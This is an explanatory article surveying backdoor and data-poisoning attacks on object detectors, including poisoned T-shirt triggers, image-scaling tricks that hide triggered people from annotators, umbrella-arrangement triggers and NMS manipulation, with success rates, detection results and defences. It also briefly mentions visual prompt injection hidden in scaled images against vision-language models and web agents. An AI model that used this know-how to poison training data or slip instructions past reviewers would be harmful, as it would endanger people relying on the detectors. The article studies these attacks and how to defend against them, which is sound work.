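Dunnett and colleagues also tested deleting boxes from the annotations, with a blue square as the trigger. Faster R-CNN missed only about 4% of traffic signs with the square pasted on, and 0.5% of real signs carrying a physical version. On COCO, however, it missed 40% of triggered objects, compared with 35% for FCOS, a one-stage detector, and 97% for the transformer-based DINO. The number of stages therefore doesn't reliably predict a detector's vulnerability, and choosing Faster R-CNN does not by itself prevent the attack.

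An attacker who controls training can overcome this resistance. Ma and colleagues changed the training procedure so that Faster R-CNN learned more consistently to treat the wearer as background. With the same small share of poisoned images, the average ASR rose from 14.3% to 94.0%, and the lowest result on any video was 83%. The mAP was 79.8, the same as a clean model's.

### Poisoned data, outsourced training and pretrained models

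In the experiments, the attacker supplies annotated images (which Ma and colleagues call data outsourcing), controls training (which they call model outsourcing), or supplies a pretrained model. The averages below cover the same 16 attack videos and exclude the two indoor crowd scenes.

| What the attacker provides | Detector | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated images | YOLOv3 | 97.9% |
| Annotated images | YOLOv4 | 98.6% |
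| Annotated images | CenterNet | 99.0% |
| Annotated images | Faster R-CNN | 14.3% |
| A model trained with a modified procedure | Faster R-CNN | 94.0% |
| A pretrained model, which the victim retrains | CenterNet | 78.5% |

The two versions of the study describe this access differently. *Dangerous Cloaking* warned people who outsource training or use pretrained models. The 2025 version adds data outsourcing and cites the YOLO and CenterNet results as evidence. This is a fair reading, because those attacks needed only poisoned data. It also makes the threat more serious, since a company may have many data suppliers who never touch its training code.

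Other claims became more modest. *Dangerous Cloaking* claimed to be the first work to show that object detectors were "inherently susceptible" to physical backdoors. Gu and colleagues had already used a real Post-it note in 2017 to make a detector misclassify a sign, though not to hide it. The 2025 version no longer claims to be first and compares itself with nine other studies, including the same group's *TransCAB* (2022), which used poisoned images whose annotations look correct. The new Faster R-CNN results also show that susceptibility depends on the detector and on the attacker's access. Both versions say that validation accuracy cannot reveal the backdoor, which is true unless the validation set includes the shirt.

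Ma and colleagues argue that a small amount of poisoned data can pass for ordinary annotation noise, but their own images are a doubtful example. They say the people in their footage are usually so prominent that annotation errors are extremely rare, so a reviewer should also be able to spot a missing box easily. The annotation errors that Penquitt and colleagues found in COCO support this doubt, since most of the missing boxes belonged to small or ambiguous objects. A reviewer who collected the clearly visible people without boxes would find hundreds of images of the same blue shirt.

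An attacker might not need to supply any images. If a client's own footage showed employees in uniform, a dishonest annotation contractor could leave out the boxes around them. This would be annotation-only poisoning, and people in other clothes would serve as the contrast examples. Ma and colleagues did not test this version.

The test of the pretrained case simulated a user who wants the backdoored CenterNet to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. Retraining the model on images from VOC and COCO lowered its average ASR from 99.0% to 78.5%. The attack still worked in every frame counted in the four videos shot from within 2 metres, but ASR averaged 71% in the other twelve, with a low of 53%. A quick test at close range could therefore reveal a backdoor that has survived retraining, if the tester knows which shirt triggers it.

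The attacker planted the original CenterNet backdoor by poisoning the data, without controlling the training. The publisher of such a model could be an earlier victim who trained it in good faith on someone else's images.

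## Poisoned images whose annotations look correct

Anyone who looks through the images poisoned by the T-shirt attack can see people in blue bear shirts without boxes. *TransCAB*, which the same group first posted in 2022 as MACAB and published in 2023, aims to remove that evidence. At full size, its poisoned images show ordinary scenes in which every object has the right box and class. But when the training software shrinks an image to the detector's input size, a person in the blue shirt appears without a box.

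This is a form of clean-annotation poisoning, which researchers who study image classifiers usually call clean-label poisoning. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the usual method as subtly interfering with how a network represents images internally. Ma and colleagues exploited the resizing step instead. They rejected the established version of the usual method because it requires the attacker to know which network the victim will start from, and it works only if the victim fine-tunes that network instead of training one from scratch.

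### How an image can change when it shrinks

Photographs are usually much larger than the images a detector accepts. In most of these experiments, the YOLO models took images of 416 × 416 pixels. Suppose a photograph is 2,080 pixels square. To shrink it by a factor of five, the simplest resizing method keeps one pixel from each 5 × 5 block and discards the other 24. Someone who changes only the pixels that will be kept controls the entire small image but leaves 96% of the photograph unchanged. To a person, the scattered changes look like faint noise, if they are visible at all.

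*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced image-scaling attacks, and *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied them to the training data of classifiers. The attacker has to know the input size and the resizing function, but doesn't need to control training or know the victim's other settings. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic because there are few default settings and most people keep them. They list only three common input sizes for YOLOv4.

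Not every default resizing function is vulnerable, however. Some average all the pixels in a block, so a small subset cannot decide the result. One of these, area scaling, is among the common YOLO settings that *TransCAB* lists. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) counts three popular methods in the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries as vulnerable, but only the simplest method in the Pillow library. A team's exposure to this attack can therefore depend on a setting that nobody chose deliberately.

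### Why the two versions must share a scene

The annotations refer to the large image, and the training software scales the boxes down with it. When a 2,080-pixel photograph is reduced to 416 pixels, the top-left corner of a bicycle's box moves from (1,000, 1,200) to (200, 240). The box is still useful only if the small image also has a bicycle there. If the hidden image showed a different street, all the boxes would land on arbitrary parts of it.

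Ma and colleagues therefore built both versions from one photograph. The hidden version showed a person in the bear shirt that served as the trigger, and the visible version had that person edited out. The other objects stayed in place, so their boxes fitted both versions. For a misclassification attack, they replaced the person in the visible version with a dining table. The reviewer sees a table in a box labelled "dining table", but the detector receives the person in the bear shirt with the same box and label.

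They also tried using unrelated images as the visible version. The disappearance attack hid the wearer about as often as before, but the detector also missed other people and even bicycles in the same frames, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. The misclassification attack failed almost completely because it needs a box around the wearer to label with the false class, and an unrelated image has no box in the right place.

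The detector therefore trains on the same kind of data as in the T-shirt attack. The annotations are correct only for the image the reviewer saw.

### Twenty images out of 14,041

Ma and colleagues used the same PASCAL VOC training set as in the T-shirt attack and again tested the detectors on videos of people wearing the shirt. With 20 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.14%, the disappearance attack on YOLOv4 could exceed an average attack success rate of 80%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Each poisoned image took about half an hour to generate on a personal computer, so a set of 20 would take about ten hours.

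With so few images, the result depended heavily on which ones were used. The team drew ten random sets of 20 images and trained a model on each. They singled out two of these models, with ASRs of 59.0% and 94.3%. The weaker model's set contained more images of the wearer from behind, which do not show the bear. Ma and colleagues also say that the stronger model's set covered the six filming locations more evenly, but the difference is small, with 1 to 7 images per location compared with 0 to 8 in the weaker model's set.

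They then chose three sets with these two features in mind, which scored 90.0%, 94.3% and 90.8%. The 94.3% score matches that of the best random set to two decimal places, so it may come from the same set, which would leave only two new tests of the explanation. Even with these sets, the attack's success varied between videos, with an ASR of 52% on the worst one.

The same poisoned images can work on several detectors because they depend on the resizing step, not on the network. At an input size of 416 pixels, images with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91.6% on YOLOv4 had an ASR of 86.4% on YOLOv3. But at 512 pixels, a set with an ASR of 95.2% on YOLOv4 had only 36.1% on CenterNet.

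CenterNet seems simply to need more poisoned images. At a poison rate of 0.2%, or about 28 images, its ASR rose to 74.2% for a random set and 83.6% for a selected one. At 0.5%, or about 70 images, it reached 98.3%. The two larger sets that the team reused on YOLOv4 both reached an ASR of 98% or more. An attacker who does not know the victim's detector could therefore add a few dozen more images and still poison only a tiny share of the dataset.

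### Why Faster R-CNN learned the false class more easily

The misclassification attack reversed the detectors' ranking from the T-shirt videos, where deleting boxes had little effect on Faster R-CNN. With 20 poisoned images, Faster R-CNN classified the wearer as a dining table about 93% of the time. YOLOv4 needed a higher poison rate to reach 80%, and CenterNet stayed below 80% even at a poison rate of 0.5%.

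Ma and colleagues explain this by how each detector selects its training examples. One-stage detectors such as YOLO train on very many background examples, so a disappearance attack has many chances to influence them by turning the wearer into background. If the wearer's box instead has a false class, the detector learns that class only from the few predictions that match the box. Background examples vastly outnumber these predictions in YOLO, so the attacker needs more poisoned images. Faster R-CNN trains on a more even mixture of objects and background, which gives each falsely labelled object more weight.

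The explanation fits both sets of results, but the team did not test it by changing the mixture in either detector. They also reported no TDR for the misclassification attack, so some successful frames may contain both labels.

### Detecting the altered images

Ma and colleagues tested whether *Decamouflage* (2020), a set of methods for detecting scaling attacks, could find their poisoned images. They ran it on 34 poisoned images and 34 clean ones. The first method shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The second applies a filter and makes a similar comparison. The third looks for spikes in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of repeating patterns. The attacker's changes can produce such spikes because they lie on a regular grid.

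| Method | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, compare pixel values (default threshold) | 38% | 18% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare pixel values (higher threshold) | 44% | 0% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare visual structure | 76% | 18% |
| Filter and compare (two versions) | 100% | 0% |
| Count spikes in the frequency spectrum | 29% | 56% |

The shared scene also helps the attack here, because the two versions differ only where the wearer stands and a comparison of the whole images shows little change. The 56% false alarm rate may overstate the problem with the last method, because the team had already erased a person from each of the "clean" photographs, and editing can also disturb the spectrum.

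Ma and colleagues overstate a little when they call the detection ineffective. With the higher threshold, the first method caught 19 of the 34 poisoned images and flagged none of the 34 clean ones. At that rate it would catch about 11 of the 20 poisoned images in the main attack, and a buyer needs only a few to know that something is wrong with a supplier. But the team chose this threshold themselves, and 34 clean images are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 8%, which would mean over 1,000 false alarms in their dataset.

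Quiring and colleagues later ran a larger test, with 585 altered images and 585 clean ones for each resizing method, half of them used for calibration. In the harder version, only a small square in the corner changed when the image shrank, and the older methods, including those from *Decamouflage*, did no better than guessing. Quiring and colleagues calculated where in the spectrum the spikes from a given resizing step should appear and looked only there. This method was 89.8% accurate and flagged about 1% of clean images. Because half the test images were altered, these figures imply that it caught about 81% of the altered ones. Combined with a method that compares small patches of the image, it caught 86% and flagged 2% of clean images.

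Quiring and colleagues did not test the T-shirt images, but these might be easier to catch because a person takes up more of an image than their square did. An attacker who knows about the spectrum check can evade it. When Quiring and colleagues altered the images to suppress the spikes, the check's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and the backdoor worked as often as before. Comparing pixels directly is harder to evade but misses more small changes.

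### Preventing the change

It is easier to stop the hidden image from appearing than to find it. *TransCAB* proposes two steps:

- **Use an unusual input size.** The hidden image appears properly only at the size for which the attacker prepared it.
- **Resize twice.** The software first shrinks each image to a random intermediate size and then to the size the detector needs. The intermediate width and height should not be whole-number multiples of the final ones, because the attack can occasionally survive in that case.

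Ma and colleagues say their experiments confirmed the second step, but they give no figures. The first step relies on keeping the input size secret. A supplier may learn the size from the client's documentation. *Seeing is Not Believing* describes scaling attacks that succeeded against commercial cloud services whose resizing details were hidden. An attacker can also prepare images for several sizes. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 60 poisoned images would cover all three common sizes for YOLOv4.

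Changing the resizing function removes the cause. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) developed a defence of this kind in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, which *TransCAB* also cites. Every pixel in the large image must affect the small one, so that an attacker would have to alter the photograph visibly. Many libraries offer this as area scaling or as an "antialiasing" option. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing completely removed the threat in its experiments and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. For most teams this is the best choice, since it does not depend on what the attacker knows.

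*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* points out that prevention does not reveal whether anyone manipulated the data. The poisoned images become harmless, but the team may keep buying from the same supplier. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend using prevention and detection together.

### Inspect the image that the model receives

The attack depends on people checking images before the software resizes them. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the same method against software that finds lane markings, and notes that a defender could recognise the poisoned samples by looking at the resized images. Few people would do so, because resizing and training usually happen in one automatic process.

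A team can save the images as they enter the network, draw the scaled boxes on them and review the results. The person in the bear shirt would then be as obvious as in the original T-shirt attack. A script can help by shrinking each image twice, once with the function used in training and once with area scaling, and comparing the two versions patch by patch. The versions should look much the same for an ordinary photograph, but a person would appear in only one version of a poisoned image.

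Automatic checks for missing boxes, such as those Penquitt and colleagues tested, could also work if the checking detector resizes images with the same function as in training. If it uses area scaling instead, it will receive the harmless version and find no missing boxes.

In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) made images look different to a person than to a model without resizing them, by exploiting the transparency layer that some image files contain and many vision systems overlook. Resizing also remains a problem. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid written instructions in images so that current vision-language models could read them only after the images were shrunk. Saving the exact input to the network, after all preprocessing, guards against all of these attacks.

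### Triggers in the background, with true annotations

Checking the resized images does not help if the annotations are correct at every size. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) assumed an attacker who can alter images but not annotations. They described their attack as the first on object detectors to leave the annotations clean, although MACAB had appeared the year before.

In the disappearance attack, the attacker pastes a small square of coloured noise into the background of training images, away from all the boxes. The annotations stay correct because the patch is not an object that should be labelled. The detector learns to associate the patch with background, so when the patch later appears on a person or a car, the detector may treat that area as background too. Unlike BadDet's version, this attack can hide objects of any class.

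The generation attack instead makes the detector report objects that aren't there. Cheng and colleagues put the patch in the middle of every hair dryer in the training set and left the boxes and class names unchanged. The detector learned to associate the patch with hair dryers, and then reported one wherever the patch appeared. Hair dryers are so rare in COCO that this meant altering only 0.16% of the images, or about 190.

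To rule out the possibility that the patch was just covering the objects, the researchers tested disappearance only on objects that were at least five times as wide and five times as high as the patch and that the detector had found without the patch. They also ran the test on clean detectors.

| Detector | Poison rate for disappearance | Disappearance ASR | Disappearance, clean detector | Generation ASR |
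|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% |

The mAP on clean images fell by less than one point in every case. However, the disappearance results for DETR and Faster R-CNN are much less worrying than they look, because they used a poison rate of 100%, meaning that every training image contained the patch five times. No supplier who provides only part of a dataset could do that, and any reviewer would notice. The main claim, an ASR above 92% at a poison rate of 5%, applies to YOLOv3. At 1%, or roughly 1,200 images, the ASR on YOLOv3 dropped to 43.9%.

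The disappearance attack probably needs so many images because none of them teaches the detector directly to ignore an object with the trigger on it. Unlike in BadDet and the T-shirt attack, the trigger never appears on an object during training. The detector has to apply what it learned from triggers on walls and roads to a person who still looks like a person.

After Cheng and colleagues trained an infected model further on 21,000 clean images, the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time and the generation attack close to 100%. The patch also triggered the backdoors in an infected model on images from BDD100K, a driving dataset it had not trained on, with ASRs of 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for generation.

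This attack presents a defender with the opposite problem from the resizing trick. Checking for wrong or missing boxes does not help, because there are none. But the trigger is visible in the images, so a defender could find it by searching for the same pattern in many unrelated scenes, or in every example of a rare class. A half-transparent patch still gave an ASR of 98.7% for disappearance, but that test again used a poison rate of 100%, so it does not show that a faint patch would work if only a small share of the data were poisoned.

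All these triggers were digital, including the patches pasted onto driving images. The patch also had a fixed size in pixels, whereas a real sticker would look smaller from farther away. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the patch to the size of each object, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by about 20 percentage points.

In principle, a real object could replace the patch. Annotators box only the classes on their list, so they would correctly ignore an unfamiliar sign or ornament in the background. An attacker could leave such an object where a company collects its footage and would need no access to the files. However, the object would have to appear in a great many images, and it would look different in each.

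In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) propose a similar attack for LiDAR, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars. An attacker attaches an object to some of the cars that a data-collection vehicle records, and annotators correctly label them as cars. A detector trained on these scans may then report a pedestrian or cyclist carrying the object as a car. With a poison rate of 0.5%, this worked 73% of the time on one detector. Parsons and Li inserted the object into existing scans digitally, and they leave open whether a real one would work.

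## Two ordinary objects in a certain position as the trigger

The T-shirt attack needs a particular shirt, and somebody has to get photographs of it into the training set. A contractor who only annotates images usually can't do that, because the client supplies the photographs and gets back only boxes and class names. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that a dishonest contractor could still carry out. Their trigger is a person under an umbrella. Any person and any umbrella will do, because the backdoor responds to their relative position.

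The attacker poisons only the annotations, so a client who checks the image files for tampering will find nothing. The attacker also has no influence on the training process.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) had already used an arrangement as the trigger in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*. They made a version of YOLOv3 that detected a traffic light when a person held an umbrella overhead. By searching the COCO annotations for boxes that overlapped in the right way, they found 836 suitable photographs, about 0.7% of the training images. In other tests, a person walking a dog was detected as a stop sign, and a keyboard with a mouse as a toaster. But Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model and hands it over, and they tested real objects in front of a camera with only a few photographs. Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker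 much less access and tested the result on video.

### How two boxes define the trigger

*CIS-BA* describes each box by its left, top, right and bottom edges, measured in pixels from the top-left corner of the image. A larger vertical number therefore means lower down. A person counts as being under an umbrella if all three of these conditions hold:

- umbrella top < person top < umbrella bottom
- umbrella left < person left < umbrella right
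- umbrella left < person right < umbrella right

In other words, the top of the person's box must lie within the height of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person must lie within its width. Suppose an honest annotator has recorded:

- person: left 100, top 150, right 180, bottom 390
- umbrella: left 70, top 110, right 210, bottom 180

The person's top edge, at 150, lies between 110 and 180, and the side edges, at 100 and 180, lie between 70 and 210, so the pair qualifies. If the umbrella were 40 pixels further to the right, its box would run from 110 to 250, and the pair would not qualify because the person's left edge would fall outside it. A furled umbrella carried at the person's side is too narrow to qualify.

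For a misclassification attack, the attacker changes the person's label from "person" to "stop sign" and leaves the box where it is. For a disappearance attack, the attacker deletes the person's annotation. The umbrella keeps its correct annotation in both cases. Zhao and colleagues also tried falsifying the annotations of both objects.

The conditions use only numbers already in the annotation file. In COCO, 1,779 of the 118,287 training images had at least one qualifying pair, which gives a poison rate of 1.5%. These images contained 3,645 qualifying pairs, about two per image.

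All the other people in COCO keep their correct annotations, including people standing beside an umbrella. They serve as contrast examples, like the black and yellow bear shirts in the T-shirt attack, but the attacker does not have to film them.

The conditions describe only the two-dimensional bounding boxes, so a person sitting under a parasol, or walking in front of someone else's open umbrella, would also meet them if the boxes lined up.

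To find a partner for the class they want to attack, Zhao and colleagues score each candidate:

score = share of pairs whose boxes overlap + average IoU of the pairs

A high score means the two objects often appear in close contact, as people and umbrellas do. A defender could rank class pairs the same way to decide which arrangements to test first.

### How well it worked on video

Zhao and colleagues trained the published pretrained weights of YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the poisoned dataset for 10 and 15 passes, changing only the batch size from the default settings. On COCO's 5,000 validation images, the mAP of YOLOv3 fell from 68.9 to 68.0 with the misclassification backdoor and to 68.6 with the disappearance backdoor. YOLOv8 stayed within 0.2 points of its clean score of 67.7.

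They then filmed nine videos with an iPhone 13. They report a total of 17,100 frames, though the counts in their tables add up to 17,000. At 60 frames per second, that is less than five minutes of footage. In the first six videos, the umbrella stays in the trigger position while the light, distance or angle changes. In the last three, it moves in and out of that position, and the table's count includes only the frames that meet the conditions.

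| Video | Scene | Trigger frames | YOLOv3, misclassified | YOLOv3, disappeared | YOLOv8, misclassified | YOLOv8, disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indoors, 1–11 m, turning up to 90° either way | 1,920 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Backlit corridor, 4–12 m | 660 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Strong sunlight, 3–9 m, turning | 720 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 | Shade and sunlight, 4–8 m | 660 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
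| 5 | Indoors, 5.5 m, full turn | 1,140 | 99.9% | 100% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| 6 | Indoors, 1–17 m | 780 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 7 | Umbrella moving, 5.5 m | 3,732 | 98.8% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 8 | As video 7, different person | 1,201 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 9 | As video 7, different umbrella | 2,988 | 95.7% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 91.9% |

The bear T-shirt worked only while the bear faced the camera. In video 5, the person turned in a full circle and the attack still worked in more than 95% of frames. It also worked at up to 17 metres, compared with about 10 in the T-shirt tests. An open umbrella is large and looks similar from every side, and the pretrained detectors could already recognise people and umbrellas, so the attack did not depend on a small logo.

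When the attack targeted both objects at once, YOLOv3 classified the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat in almost every trigger frame. Making both disappear worked in 95.4% of trigger frames.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a clean detector missed the person in the same videos, so the umbrella may have caused a few of the disappearances simply by blocking the view. They also do not report TDR, so some of the "stop signs" may have carried a second, correct label. The three videos with a moving umbrella were all shot indoors at the same distance, with two people and two umbrellas in total.

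The attack needs the arrangement to be fairly common in the client's images. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images, the ASR rose with the poison rate and levelled off once that rate passed 0.9%, or about 1,060 images. They measured this only for misclassification, on YOLOv3 and video 7, so other arrangements may need more or fewer poisoned images. If a dataset has too few examples of an arrangement, they advise the attacker to choose another.

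It is also unclear whether the umbrella images left out of the poisoned set stayed in the training data with correct annotations. This matters because clients often divide annotation among several contractors. If one contractor falsified the annotations on a tenth of the umbrella images, the detector would learn the opposite from the other nine tenths.

### When the backdoor activates by mistake

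The network is trained on images and false annotations, not on the three conditions themselves, and it learns a visual pattern that mostly agrees with those conditions. Zhao and colleagues examined this in YOLOv3, which makes predictions on several grids of different resolutions. In an image of three people, one of them under an umbrella, the 40 × 40 grid gave a high stop-sign score for that person and low scores for the other two. The umbrella had no effect on the 80 × 80 grid's scores, probably because each of its cells draws on too small an area of the image to include both objects.

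The last three videos also contained 3,199 frames that did not meet the conditions, but the backdoor still activated in some of them. On average, YOLOv3 misclassified the person in 1.1% of these frames and failed to detect the person in 0.5%, while the figures for YOLOv8 were 3.9% and 1.6%. The worst result was in video 9, where YOLOv8 misclassified the person in 11% of the frames.

In that video, both the false activations and the failed attacks came from frames close to the limits of the conditions, such as those where the person's edge nearly lined up with the umbrella's. Errors are expected there because moving a box by one pixel can change whether the pair qualifies without visibly changing the picture. The low rates in the other videos show that the umbrella's position matters, not only its presence.

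But these frames show only people with umbrellas, so we can't tell from them whether an awning, a wide hat or the roof of a bus shelter could activate the backdoor. In the face-recognition study, Wenger and colleagues found that everyday accessories often activated backdoors trained on a bandana. Backdoors trained on sunglasses had few false activations, which the researchers attribute to three people in the clean training data who wore ordinary glasses. How selective a backdoor is therefore depends on which similar objects the clean data contains.

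### Triggers already present in public datasets

People under umbrellas are one of many combinations an attacker could use. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public datasets, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers without new photographs.

The researchers represented each dataset as a graph in which each point is a class of object and the line between two points records how many images contain both. A promising trigger often appears with many other classes. From those classes, they selected ones that seldom appear with each other, because otherwise the model might associate the wrong object with the false label. Jeans in Open Images, for instance, often appear with guitars, motorcycles, skateboards and umbrellas. Giving all the images that contain jeans the same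 false class would make jeans the trigger. Other candidates included chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs.

The attacks were much weaker than in *CIS-BA*. With 20% of the training images poisoned, models trained on Open Images gave the attacker's class for 68% of the images that contained the trigger. Their accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. These models were classifiers, which give one label to the whole image, and the position of the trigger made no difference. The study therefore shows that public data contains many possible triggers, but not that each would work on an object detector.

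The researchers also excluded triggers such as "man" and "human hand", because people often appear in photographs and would activate the backdoor unintentionally. Zhao and colleagues, however, chose a trigger that always includes a person.

### *Phantom* and the step that removes duplicate boxes

*Phantom* uses the overlap between two ordinary objects to interfere with non-maximum suppression (NMS). In its main illustration, a person in front of a sheep makes the detector report a dog.

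For this misclassification attack, the attacker gives a sheep a second, false box labelled "dog", which overlaps the correct box but sits further to the right. Training then teaches the detector to propose both boxes. It also enforces an order of confidence, with the person highest, the sheep next and the dog lowest. Suppose that all the boxes have the same top and bottom edges and that NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a more confident one exceeds 0.5:

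| Proposed box | Left edge | Right edge | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75 | 175 | 0.9 |
| Sheep | 100 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Dog (false) | 125 | 225 | 0.5 |

The sheep's box has an IoU of 0.6 with each of the others, while the IoU between the person and the dog is only 0.33. When no person is present, the sheep's box has the highest confidence and NMS deletes the dog's box. When a person is present, the person's box ranks first and NMS deletes the sheep's box. With the sheep's box gone, NMS keeps the dog's box because it doesn't overlap the person's enough to be deleted, and the detector outputs a person and a dog.

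The other attacks differ in the extra boxes they add. The mislocalisation attack labels the false box "sheep" instead of "dog", and the generation attack adds two boxes, one on each side of the sheep. The disappearance attack adds none, because the person's box is enough to delete the sheep's.

This explanation requires NMS to compare boxes of different classes. Under the usual setting, NMS compares only boxes of the same class, so a person's box could not delete a sheep's. The false dog box would also remain alongside the sheep's when nobody was there, if its confidence was above the user's threshold. A team assessing its exposure should first check whether its NMS compares boxes across classes.

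The attack as published requires control of training as well as access to the annotations, because *Phantom* adds a second term to the loss that penalises the network whenever the three confidences are in the wrong order. The disappearance attack depends entirely on this altered training, since it leaves the annotations unchanged. In the other versions, the extra boxes might have some effect by themselves, but the success rates below come from using both the boxes and the added loss term.

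The poisoned images number at most a tenth of the clean ones, or about 9% of the total. Across four recent versions of YOLO, the misclassification, generation and disappearance attacks had attack success rates of 78.5% to 89.2% on COCO and 90.7% to 98.0% on VOC. All the COCO figures are multiples of 1/65, so each test probably used only 65 images. If so, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the YOLO versions.

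Overall mAP fell by at most 0.6 points, but AP-v, the average precision for the class under attack, is harder to interpret. The tables mark lower AP-v as better, yet in the disappearance attack on YOLOv8, AP-v on COCO is 75.3, the same as for the clean model, while the ASR is 81.5%. If the trigger had been present throughout the test images, AP-v should have fallen sharply. It probably reflects mostly objects without the trigger, in which case it measures the attack's side effects and not its success.

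If that reading is right, some side effects are large. AP-v on COCO falls by 10 to 12 points in the mislocalisation attack and by 15 to 19 points in the generation attack. A buyer who compared each class's average precision with a clean model's would see a clear drop in one class.

Huo and colleagues report that the attack does not work on detectors without NMS, such as DETR. In the same supplement, they also say the results hold for a transformer-based detector, but the accompanying tables list only YOLO models. The attack as described should also fail on recent versions of YOLO that have dropped NMS. Switching to a different form of NMS may not prevent the attack, since Huo and colleagues say it still worked with several of them, though they give no success rates.

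They also filmed real people and cars outdoors. When a person's box overlapped a car's, the detector labelled the person as a pizza in one demonstration and failed to detect the person in another. The supplement describes the failure to detect the person as stable across viewpoints and distances, but gives no figures and later describes the attack as highly sensitive to the trigger's size and position.

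### Bystanders and ordinary test images

An attacker who relies on a common arrangement cannot control who activates the backdoor. In their work on faces, Wenger and colleagues warned that objects resembling a physical trigger could set off a backdoor and make the model's owner suspicious, perhaps even before the model is deployed. The umbrella makes this problem worse because a stranger who walks past under one meets the trigger's conditions exactly.

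The same should happen during testing. If people under umbrellas are as common in COCO's validation images as in its training images, about 75 of the 5,000 validation images contain the trigger, with roughly 150 qualifying pairs. The backdoored detectors presumably made mistakes on most of these pairs. Yet mAP barely changed, because the pairs involve only a small share of the people in the validation set and "person" is only one of COCO's 80 classes.

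The effect on the "stop sign" class may have been larger. Stop signs are much rarer than people in COCO, so 150 false ones could noticeably lower that class's average precision. Even with a fall of only 0.18 points in YOLOv8's mAP, a single class could have lost 14 points. Zhao and colleagues give no results by class, so their claim that a performance evaluation would struggle to reveal the backdoor holds only for an evaluator who looks at the overall score. An evaluator who inspected the most confident false stop-sign detections would repeatedly see people with umbrellas.

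An attacker who can edit only annotations cannot easily avoid this by choosing a rarer arrangement. The arrangement must appear in enough training images for the detector to learn it, and test images from the same source will contain it about as often. At the 0.9% level, a test set of 5,000 images would include about 45 examples. But an attacker who supplies images can use an object that appears nowhere else, as Ma and colleagues did with the bear shirt.

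However, the tests reveal the errors only if the test annotations are correct. A client who sends the training and test images to the same contractor may get both back with the same falsifications. A detector that misses everyone under an umbrella would score well, because the test annotations omit those people too. The client can avoid this at a modest cost by having a second contractor annotate the test images or by annotating them in-house.

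Once the detector is in use, how quickly people discover the problem depends largely on the type of error. If a car's display showed a stop sign in place of every pedestrian with an umbrella, someone would report it on the first rainy day. If the detector missed those pedestrians instead, the cause could go unidentified for longer, because rain and partial occlusion also make people harder to detect. An attacker who wants to cause widespread harm may not mind that bystanders activate the backdoor, but one who wants to get past a particular camera unnoticed would probably prefer a rarer trigger.

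*Phantom* has the same problem, but its severity depends on the pair of objects. In city traffic, people seldom stand in front of sheep, but they constantly overlap with cars. If the backdoor responded to every overlap between a person and a car, the first street scenes in a test would reveal it. The backdoor's sensitivity to size and position would make these accidental activations less frequent, but would also make the attack less reliable.

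A defender could also find the umbrella attack by checking the annotations. The misclassification version relabels up to 3,645 people as stop signs. These would probably outnumber the real stop signs in COCO, and many of their boxes would be tall and narrow. In the disappearance version, the dataset would contain umbrellas but no annotated person in the trigger position under any of them.

A script could search for such gaps by plotting, for each pair of classes, where one box lies relative to the other and looking for an empty region with sharp edges. Honest annotators miss some people, but they don't leave out everyone whose box falls between the left and right edges of an umbrella while annotating people a few pixels to the side. Zhao and colleagues did not test this check, and an attacker could blur the edges by keeping the annotations of some people who meet the trigger condition, though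 this might weaken the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack evaded three existing defences, but they give test results for only two.

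## Road signs filmed outdoors, and a 2026 re-test of published attacks

The people in the shirt and umbrella videos stood or walked within 17 metres of a phone camera. Detection from a car is harder because a road sign first appears as a small patch of pixels, the view changes as the car approaches, and a sticker on the sign may cover only a few pixels. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested backdoors in these conditions, using physical triggers on traffic signs and vehicles filmed from moving cars and drones.

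Most earlier attacks planted the backdoor by pasting a digital trigger into the training images. This works on classifiers, including the face-recognition models of Wenger and colleagues, but Doan and colleagues found that it did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. A likely reason is that pasted patches look much more uniform than real stickers.

### Adding triggered objects to empty parts of the scene

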